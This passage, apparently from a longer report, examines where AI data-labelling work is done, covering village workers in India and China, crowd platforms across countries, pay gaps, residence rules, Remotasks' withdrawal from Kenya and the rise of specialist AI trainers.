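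Some Indian data workers live in villages. *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes Chandmani Kerketta, who labels data from home at night in the eastern state of Jharkhand and helps on the family farm by day. Kerketta had previously taken a computer course at the village school and worked as an office assistant at a data-processing firm in the state capital. Another worker in Jharkhand, Anju Kumari, gets online through a fibre-optic network laid by Indian Railways. Both villages have good enough internet connections, but Kerketta had also seen other people do such work, an advantage that many villagers lack.

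### Half of the world's annotators?

AFP also reports an estimate by Scry AI, an American company, that at least 200,000 annotators work in India's villages and small towns, roughly half of the world's data-labelling workforce. This implies a world total of about 400,000, but Sixth Tone's expert says China alone has nearly 2 million labellers. If that is right, rural and small-town Indians are at most 9% of the total, even if no other country has any labellers.

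Worldwide counts that reach the hundreds of millions are even further away, though they include freelancers and inactive accounts. Scry AI may have counted only full-time annotators, or only those who work for Western companies. AFP does not give the company's definition, so the "half" is best ignored.

The figure of 200,000 could still be roughly right. NextWealth, Objectways and iMerit, another large labelling company, together have about 13,000 employees, or 7% of that number, and some of them work in big cities or abroad. For the figure to be right, the remaining workers would have to be spread across many smaller firms or work from home.

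FiftyTwo also cites a figure from the Indian trade association NASSCOM that over 80% of data annotation employees come from rural, semi-rural and underserved backgrounds. This figure describes who gets the jobs and doesn't show where the offices are. A farmer's child who now labels pictures in Hyderabad has a rural background, and "underserved" may well include poor people who grew up in a city.

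### Data work by phone

Most villages have no labelling centre, but many villagers have a phone. Drawing exact outlines on a phone is awkward, so researchers in India have tried tasks that suit phones better.

In *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (2019), Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues built an app that asked people in rural India to type handwritten Hindi or Marathi words, shown one at a time. The participants were fairly new to digital devices and read mainly local languages. In a two-week study using cheap smartphones, they typed 96.7% of the words correctly. The researchers concluded that a platform with such workers could perform about as well as a professional transcription firm.

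*ReCall* (2019) tested a system that let people without smartphones phone in and transcribe recordings by speaking. Over two weeks, 24 low-income villagers made 5,879 calls and completed 29,000 tasks, and their transcripts were 85% accurate. They earned 20,500 rupees in total, about 850 rupees ($12) each, or 0.7 rupees per task. Both studies were short, and participants may have worked harder because the tasks were new. Chopra and colleagues recommended limits on use of the app because participants were so enthusiastic.

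A much larger experiment tested whether people would take such work if offered it. For *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) recruited 1,670 households in and near Kolkata. Each included a woman who had no job, could read Hindi or Bangla and had access to an Android phone. The researchers didn't mention work when recruiting the women, to avoid attracting only those looking for it. They then offered some of the women, chosen at random, a month of part-time work for Karya, a non-profit that runs data tasks on smartphones. The women read sentences aloud and answered questions to help train speech recognition in their languages.

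The job offers also varied at random. When women had to work in a nearby office, 15% started the job. When they could work from home but had to keep their children away, 29% did. When they could have their children beside them, 46% to 48% did. Letting them choose their hours made little difference. Few women took the office job even though the office was within walking distance and had only female staff. A village labelling centre may therefore leave out many of the mothers it is supposed to help.

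However, women working from home were 20% slower and 4% less accurate than those working in the office. To measure this, the researchers unexpectedly let half of those with a less flexible offer switch to the most flexible job. They then compared women who had all accepted the same office job, some of whom ended up working at home, so the gap can't come from a different kind of person choosing to work at home. Interruptions are the likely cause, since women at home worked in sessions that were 25% shorter.

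Karya paid up to 1 rupee per task, or 4,000 rupees (about $50) for the month, which was about a third of an average participating household's monthly income. The average woman could attempt a week's 1,000 tasks in around eight hours, so she could earn at most about 125 rupees ($1.50) an hour. TIME, which visited Karya's workers in two villages in southern India, reports that the organisation pays at least $5 an hour, but Ho and colleagues say they paid Karya's normal rate for these tasks. Karya may have raised its pay after the experiment or may count hours differently.

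Only three of the study's eight areas were rural, all near Kolkata, and the main results combine all eight, so they may not apply to a remote village. Still, nearly half of the women accepted the most flexible job, although 69% of participants had never worked for pay. Many people who could do data work are evidently not on the platforms because nobody has offered it to them in their own language.

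Family objections can also keep women from taking jobs. Only 36% of the women said they would have the final say on taking a job. *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (2022), a Microsoft study of low-income Indian women doing crowd work, found that the women had trouble getting their families' permission and that some worked in secret, though the women also gained confidence and independence. Doing tasks at home may make office work easier to accept later. Two to three months after the first job offers, Ho and colleagues made a second round. Among women offered an office job in that round, those whose first offer had been more flexible were 8 percentage points more likely to start than those who had received no first offer.

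### What these workers have that a lone crowd worker lacks

| | Chinese company base | Indian small-town office | Karya | Open platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Shared building | Shared building | Usually home | Usually home |
| Who provides the connection | Community or local government | Employer | Worker | Worker |
| Who brings in the work | Parent company | Employer | Karya | Worker, by searching |
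| Local help | Manager from the community | Office supervisors | Local charities that help with recruitment | Only friends and relatives |

Sharing a building makes reliable internet and power affordable. Suppose a fast internet connection, a generator and the rent cost $600 a month. For 60 workers, this comes to $10 each. A crowd worker who works alone and earns $60 a month could not pay the $600, and would have to put up with a slow connection and power cuts.

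By the same arithmetic, an employer that makes $20 a month from each worker before paying these costs needs 30 workers to break even. A village with ten suitable people is too small unless somebody else pays for the building and the line. In Guizhou the community did pay, but the government had already moved several villages together to form a small town, so the centre there is not straightforward evidence that data work can be placed in villages.

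Nobody can guarantee steady orders. Base B depended entirely on B-Tech. The Chongqing contractor worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and others, so a gap in one client's orders would have hurt it less. In mid-2026, Objectways had more work than it could handle. Clients sent about 1,000 hours of video a day, but 200 people could process only 70, so it would have needed nearly 2,900 people to keep up.

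At a meeting in October 2026, the National Data Administration told China's pilot cities that, before expanding, they should survey the firms involved and map their future demand for datasets, according to National Business Daily's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会 推进高质量数据集建设“以需定供”“以用促建”* (2026). This could prevent a town from building a centre that has no customers, but it would not make orders steadier for a company like B-Tech.

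### Jobs close to home, and what they cost

For many of the workers, these are good jobs by local standards. In Qingjian, 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month was at least twice what government employees typically earned. About 70% of the staff at the county's labelling firm were mothers born in the 1990s. Yang says that many of them grew up without their parents, who had left to work in cities, and would do almost anything to stay with their own children. Jishishan, a county in Gansu province, has a centre that apparently belongs to the same programme. *Mother of two makes most of high-tech opportunity* (Yan, 2024) reports that after an earthquake in December 2023, the centre's director set out to hire more than 50 annotators so that local people could support themselves. At Desicrew in India, about 70% of the workforce are women, and for many it is their first salaried job.

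But labellers' pay fell at every type of Chinese facility that Wu and colleagues studied over the five years. Brokers in provinces such as Henan and Hebei keep looking for cheaper towns, and local governments compete by offering more support and relaxing labour rules. Some of the subsidies may therefore just move jobs from one poor town to another. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (2026) reports that contractors in India also compete on labour costs. It gives the example of someone in the town of Chittoor who works for a Hyderabad start-up and labels data for a company in London, and argues that nobody in such a chain is clearly accountable for the working conditions.

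It isn't always clear who the employer is in China either. Wu and colleagues write in one passage that a local organisation employs the workers at company bases, and in another that the technology firm hires them directly. The difference would matter a great deal if a base closed while it still owed workers wages.

Although companies preferred to hire mothers, in busy periods managers put workers with few family duties in the high-output teams and tended to give mothers simpler tasks. Since bonuses depend on output, and harder tasks often pay more, the mothers probably earned less. They also had little bargaining power. Only one company in Qingjian offered labelling jobs, and a mother who wanted to stay near her children could not easily take a job in Hangzhou.

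The subsidies can be large. Qiannan, a prefecture in Guizhou, set up a fund of 30 million yuan (about $4 million) for its data industry in 2018. It offered companies three years of help with rent, broadband and electricity and five years of tax breaks, according to KrASIA's *Data labeling jobs are coming to underdeveloped regions in China*. Some of the jobs go to people who have other options, such as the 24-year-old law graduate featured in South China Morning Post's *Data labelling jobs are coming to China’s underdeveloped regions*.

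Subsidies may still be worth paying, especially where other projects, such as pig farms, have failed. Judging this fairly would require knowing the public cost of each job and how long it lasted, and these accounts report neither. Wu and colleagues visited Base B in November 2019 and November 2020, while B-Tech was still getting the space free. Bases typically get another five years of reduced rent after that, so B-Tech may not have to pay full rent until about 2026. If it then moves to a cheaper town, the community will have no customer, though it will still have trained workers and a surveillance room.

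## How crowd work spread to more countries, and whether the spread will last

The list of countries that supply crowd work can change much faster than the list of towns with labelling centres. A crowd-work platform can close a whole country to new workers, or open another, by changing its registration page, while a company that gives up a labelling base in Guizhou has to find another building and train new staff.

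### From two countries to many

Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the platform that researchers studied most, never had a very international workforce. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis estimated in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018) that 75% of its workers lived in the United States and 16% in India. The likely reason is how Amazon paid workers in other countries. According to *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018), they could receive their earnings only as Amazon.com gift cards, which they couldn't use for expenses such as rent.

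Platforms that paid workers in other ways had a very different workforce. The first two rows below come from earlier studies that Posch and colleagues review.

| Platform | Study published | Where the workers lived |
|---|---|---|
| Microworkers | 2011 | 60% in Indonesia, Bangladesh, India and the United States combined, the rest scattered |
| CrowdFlower | 2016 | 2.8% in the United States and 8.5% in India, among about 350 respondents |
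| Mechanical Turk | 2018 | 75% in the United States, 16% in India |

CrowdFlower earned about as much as Mechanical Turk. On Microworkers, only 21% of the workforce lived in countries that the UN classed as very highly developed. Crowd work had therefore reached many poorer countries by 2011, and part of its apparent spread since then comes from researchers starting to study platforms other than Mechanical Turk. The ILO's 2018 survey, for example, covered five platforms and had respondents in 75 countries. That count is good evidence of reach, but it doesn't show how workers are distributed, because a country with one respondent counts as much as a country with 500.

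Posch and colleagues made the first large comparison between countries. They requested 900 responses from each of ten countries on CrowdFlower in late 2016 and another 900 from each in mid-2017, and kept 11,946 after removing people who failed attention checks. Equal quotas make the countries easy to compare but don't show how many workers each one has. The researchers included Venezuela because it was then the most active country on the platform, so Venezuelans had joined in large numbers by 2016, slightly before the date of about 2017 that Casilli and colleagues give.

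Workers in poorer countries also put in more hours. Venezuela, the Philippines and Indonesia had the largest shares of people spending over 20 hours a week on CrowdFlower, while many workers in the United States, Germany and Spain spent less than two. A count of workers can therefore understate how much of the work has moved to poorer countries. If 100 Americans worked two hours a week each and 50 Venezuelans worked 20, the Venezuelans would be a third of the workers but do 83% of the hours.

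Venezuelan crowd workers may also have become more educated. In 2016 and 2017, Indian respondents were more than twice as likely as Venezuelans to have a bachelor's degree. A few years later, Tubaro and colleagues found that 63% of their Venezuelan respondents were university graduates. Graduates may have joined as the economic crisis went on, but the two surveys used different platforms, and the earlier one was in English.

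In 2021, the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* reported that most demand for online work came from richer countries and most of the supply from poorer ones. Its supply figures came mainly from freelancing platforms, so they are better evidence about programmers and designers than about people who label pictures.

### Why more countries joined

The need for varied data explains why the work went to more countries better than the growth of datasets does. A company that trains a voice assistant or a face-recognition system needs many accents and faces, and it can't collect them all in one place. Larger datasets also created more work, but buyers could have hired more people in India to do it.

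Workers also had more platforms to choose from. The ILO found that the number of online work platforms roughly tripled between 2010 and 2020. Some newcomers paid through digital wallets, so people whom Mechanical Turk would have paid in gift cards could earn money instead. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, reports that firms also sought out countries with low wages, informal employment and weak labour protection.

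The pandemic then brought people who had lost other income into crowd work. According to the ILO's 2021 report, the supply of online workers rose while demand for their work fell. Many of the newcomers must have found little to do, which fits the high turnover that Tubaro and colleagues saw in Latin America in 2022. A rise in a country's registrations during those years is therefore weak evidence that its workers gained much paid work.

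### Why the worldwide counts differ

The published totals range from thousands to hundreds of millions, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9 million, forecast for 2016 | People doing microtasks of any kind |
| 163 million, published in 2021 | Accounts registered on online work platforms |
| 154 to 435 million, published in 2023 | People doing any kind of online gig work |
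| More than 70,000 in 2025 | AI trainers on the systems of one hiring company, Deel |

The figure of 163 million accounts comes from *How many online workers are there in the world?* (2021) by Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany. They estimated that only about a tenth of these accounts had ever been used to get work.

Datta and colleagues estimated for the World Bank that 154 to 435 million people do some online gig work. They extrapolated from their survey of internet users, so the estimate depends on how the survey defined gig work and whom it reached. The top of the range is almost three times the bottom and would mean that about one worker in eight worldwide does some of this work.

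Both totals include freelancers without separating out those who label data, and both may leave out employees of labelling centres, so neither can be used as a count of data workers.

The forecast of 9 million, which Posch and colleagues take from a 2015 World Bank study, comes closest to counting data workers, but it is over ten years old, and not all microtasks are data work. Deel's figure is the most recent, but it is much too small to be a world total. If the estimate of nearly 2 million labellers in China is right, China alone has almost 30 times Deel's figure.

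### Where the work was in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have no reliable total, so they have tried to map the industry from company sites, job advertisements and payroll records. Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate at Brown University, published an interactive map of labelling companies, their customers and their delivery centres. It links 13 labelling companies and 141 customers to sites in 31 countries, according to Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026). Ma says the map is not comprehensive. It uses delivery centres as a proxy for workers, so it also leaves out people who work at home through open platforms, as most of the Venezuelans and Egyptians in the surveys do.

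*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) counts more countries in Africa alone. It identified 17 firms that do data labelling or content moderation, ten of which had active operations in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. But outsourcing firms also answer phones for banks and telecoms companies, so an office in a country doesn't prove that anyone there labels data. Job titles aren't reliable evidence either, because some contracts call people "customer service representatives" even when they also do labelling and moderation.

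The same study's staff numbers are unusable. It lists 3,047,956 employees for a company called Africashore, which would make it the largest private employer in the world. It also lists 410,000 employees for Teleperformance in Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel in Kenya, which look like those companies' worldwide totals.

The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, uses online job advertisements to compare AI work across countries. Across the whole AI industry, from chips to software, medium-skill work such as data entry makes up a larger share of vacancies in low- and middle-income countries (excluding China) than in rich ones. In the first half of 2025, jobs that require AI skills, such as building models or using AI tools, made up a share of all jobs more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries. This fits the usual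 picture of poorer countries supplying the routine work. But companies rarely advertise microtasks as vacancies, so the comparison mostly covers ordinary employment.

Figures from Deel, which helps companies hire and pay people in other countries, are very different. Deel's *2025 in Review* reports that 58.2% of AI trainers were in the United States. "AI trainer" covers work from basic labelling to expert feedback on a chatbot's medical advice. The other shares below come from ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, and the last column divides them by each country's share of world population.

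| Country | Share of Deel's AI trainers | Approximate number of trainers | Share of world population | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58.2% | 40,700 | 4.2% | 14 |
| India | 7.2% | 5,000 | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| Philippines | 4.6% | 3,200 | 1.4% | 3 |
| Canada | 2.1% | 1,500 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Kenya | 1.7% | 1,200 | 0.7% | 2 |

The American figure is a share of the people on Deel's systems, although ITPro calls it a share of the world's total. More than 600 organisations hire trainers there, many of them for AI labs. Crowd workers on Microworkers and employees of Indian labelling centres would mostly be missing. Deel's figures are therefore a reasonable guide only to the newer and better-paid end of data work.

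### Remote work that is not open to everyone

Almost all of this newer work is remote, but few jobs are open to applicants worldwide. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a site that collects advertisements from dozens of platforms, listed 4,968 roles on 5 December 2026. Of these, 96% were remote, but only 18% were open worldwide.

Some platforms restrict registration by country. DataAnnotation, which pays people to train AI, lists its rival OneForma on its website as open in more than 200 countries at $15 to $25 an hour, and another rival, Stellar AI, as open only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia at $28 to $40. TELUS International AI requires workers to have lived for six months in the country whose data they check. DataAnnotation itself accepts workers from six English-speaking countries, according to the jobs blog RemoteStack,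 though the blog is not a strong source and platforms change their lists often.

Requiring workers to live in Poland makes sense if they judge whether search results suit people there, but less so if they check computer code. Residence rules for coding jobs are more likely to reflect concerns about tax, payment or fraud, or a client's wishes. The advertisements below, mostly from late 2026, show how much the rules vary even between similar jobs. They come from AITraining.jobs, Inference Jobs' *AI Training Jobs in India* and OpenTrain AI, a marketplace for data work.

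| Work | Advertised hourly pay | Open to | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking changes that AI agents make to software | Up to $100 | 16 countries, none in Africa or Asia | AITraining.jobs |
| Writing and debugging difficult software tasks | $100–150 | India and the United States | OpenTrain AI |
| Testing AI on data from mineral exploration | $80–90 | Most countries | AITraining.jobs |
| Designing teaching materials | $40–75 | About 230 countries and territories | OpenTrain AI |
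| Tutoring AI in Hebrew, Portuguese or accented English | $35–45 | Worldwide | Inference Jobs |
| Labelling and checking chatbot answers (undated) | $5 | Worldwide | OpenTrain AI |

These rules have created a trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering accounts registered in Europe and the United States. Some owners keep their accounts and hire a "tasker", usually in the Global South, to do the work for part of the pay. Country totals based on registered accounts therefore overstate rich countries' share, though nobody knows by how much.

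### When a platform leaves

Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, left Kenya in March 2024. In an email to users, the company said it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" and had removed them from their projects, and it promised to pay them for completed work (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*).

Many users had already lost access to their earnings. Okinyi (2024), a former Remotasks worker, interviewed other workers for *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. The payment service AirTM began investigating money from Remotasks in December 2023. It later froze workers' accounts, claiming the workers had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One interviewee could no longer pay rent and moved in with a friend, and another had been counting on the money for a child's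 medical bills.

Remotasks shut down in Nigeria and Pakistan as well as Kenya, and blocked new registrations in several other countries, including Thailand, according to Gold's Computerworld article about an investigation by the news site Rest of World.

The company's explanations don't fit together well. It told Rest of World that it shut down for "enhanced security protocols" and that an administrative error had kept workers from hearing about the shutdowns. Remotasks's parent company later told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed accounts because their owners broke its rules. It also said it had paid for all completed tasks. Individual rule-breaking can explain why a platform closes some accounts, but not why it emails people that it is leaving their location. Widespread account trading could explain both the closures and the emails, if the company decided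 that checking Kenyan users one by one was not worth the cost.

More recently, Kled, an app that buys people's photos and videos to train AI, withdrew from Nigeria, citing fraud. Its representative Avi Patel said it had received thousands of forged Japanese identity documents, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The withdrawal also cut off honest Nigerian users. The article blames Kled's design, which rewarded people for uploading as much as possible.

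Data work continued in Kenya after Remotasks left. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Kenyans who label pornography and impersonate chatbots, and are organising through the Data Labelers Association. Kenya also ranked fifth on Deel in 2025. But Deel has only about 1,200 Kenyan trainers, while Okinyi reports that Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries. The newer jobs may also go to different people, since someone who made a living drawing boxes round cars may not qualify to review medical diagnoses.

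### Specialists and the return to rich countries

AI developers increasingly want people who can find mistakes in a contract, a diagnosis or a program. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 that recruit lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists for leading AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Many of these workers had lost their jobs, or had recently finished advanced degrees and could not find work. The work is insecure even for them, but unlike crowd work at $2 an hour, it pays enough to compete with American salaries.

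This is the main evidence that specialist work favours rich countries. A buyer that wants advice on American law needs someone who knows it, and paralegal work was the best-paid occupation in the worldwide freelancing study. Pay on Deel follows the same pattern, with a median of $50 an hour for American men and $30 for American women. In Asia and the Pacific, the highest national median was $25.20, in Singapore and New Zealand, according to Tech Edition's *AI trainers emerge as fastest growing cross border role in global hiring*, so the medians in India and the Philippines must be lower.

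However, the widest pay gaps seem to depend at least as much on a worker's platform and specialism as on their country. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, shows that Surge AI's median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 was $300 an hour, 25 times Welo Data's $12. The site attributes this gap partly to the two companies hiring in different countries. But among roles open to US residents, the highest median rate was still 12.5 times the lowest, which was Volga Partners' $24. These comparisons are rough, because the category includes everyone from surgeons to bookkeepers, and some of the roles open to Americans are also open to other people.

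Specialist work probably also favours cities, since doctors, lawyers and researchers cluster around hospitals, courts and universities. Deel's published figures for AI trainers are broken down only by country, so they can't confirm this. For remote workers in general, ITPro reports that Deel found those in the United States now live as close to cities such as New York and San Francisco as they did in 2021, while those in Britain are moving back towards London.

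### Skilled work outside the rich countries

Specialists also live in India, Nigeria and Brazil, and some buyers hire them there. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, used annotators from India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil (8%), Pakistan (8%) and Ethiopia (4%). The vendor looked for graduates, and for the technical tasks it wanted engineers who could program. More than half of the technical group had an engineering degree. The annotators may have numbered only 25, since all the country percentages are multiples of four, so this example of skilled data work outside the rich countries doesn't show how common such work is.

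OpenTrain AI's advertisements also suggest this. Its page for Kenya listed 665 open roles, including one for an orthopaedic surgeon, with typical pay of $60 to $120 an hour. Its page *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in the United States* listed 1,153, so more than half as many roles were open to Kenyans as to Americans, though the two counts come from different dates. The Kenyan pay range is what buyers offer, not what Kenyans earn. Kenya has few orthopaedic surgeons, and most of its data workers could not apply for that role.

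The surgeons Kenya does have mostly work in Nairobi and a few other large towns. Specialist work can therefore spread to more countries while becoming more concentrated within each one.

### Languages and filmed housework

Demand for more languages should also bring in more countries. Deel reports that AI labs hire in many places partly because they often need native speakers or regional experts to check a model's answers. Karya, for example, collected speech recordings in Hindi and Bangla from people with little experience of paid work.

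But native speakers don't have to live where their language comes from. The advertisements for Hebrew and Portuguese tutors accept applicants anywhere, so a Brazilian student in Boston can compete with one in Belo Horizonte. For languages with large communities abroad, a lab may fill its positions from London and Toronto without paying anyone in the home country. Demand for a language should bring more work to its home country if its speakers have rarely emigrated, or if few people can type it.

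Location matters much more for recordings of physical work than for most data work, where the buyer doesn't care where the worker is. A developer of household robots needs video of real kitchens, and people in Karur already film their housework for $2.50 per usable hour. Such tasks require no degree and little English, and a village kitchen may be useful because it looks different from a city kitchen.

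Buyers who care where their data comes from can also exclude people. AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI* offers $70 for a set of short videos, but only to people in the United States and 17 European countries who have an iPhone and a television. If robot makers expect to sell mostly to rich households, they may mostly want videos of rich households' kitchens. Filming work will then spread only to places where they expect to sell robots, or where developers believe that footage of unfamiliar homes will make their robots more reliable.

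### Simple tasks that AI may take over

Most countries joined through simple labelling, which is the easiest work to automate, as workers in Qingjian had found by 2023. GIZ argues that people will still have to check synthetic (computer-generated) data because it can repeat old biases and miss context. This is a good reason to expect some human work to remain, though not necessarily as much as now. If one person can check what ten people used to label, demand for data would have to grow tenfold to keep all ten employed.

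The studies in the World Bank's review of AI and outsourced services disagree. Some report that AI increased the work companies send to developing countries, others find no measurable effect, and others find losses on online platforms. Because these studies cover far more than labelling, they can't establish what will happen to labelling work.

The number of countries with some data work will probably stay high, because opening a platform to another country costs little and buyers still want many languages. Workers' income is less secure, because under 20% of the roles on AITraining.jobs are open worldwide, the specialist jobs mostly need qualifications that earlier crowd workers lack, and a company can withdraw from a country in a day. Since the site checks platforms' job boards every hour, it could track how many paid hours are open to people in Kenya, India or Venezuela from year to year,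 if platforms also published how many people they hire for each role. That would be a better measure of whether the spread lasts than another count of countries.
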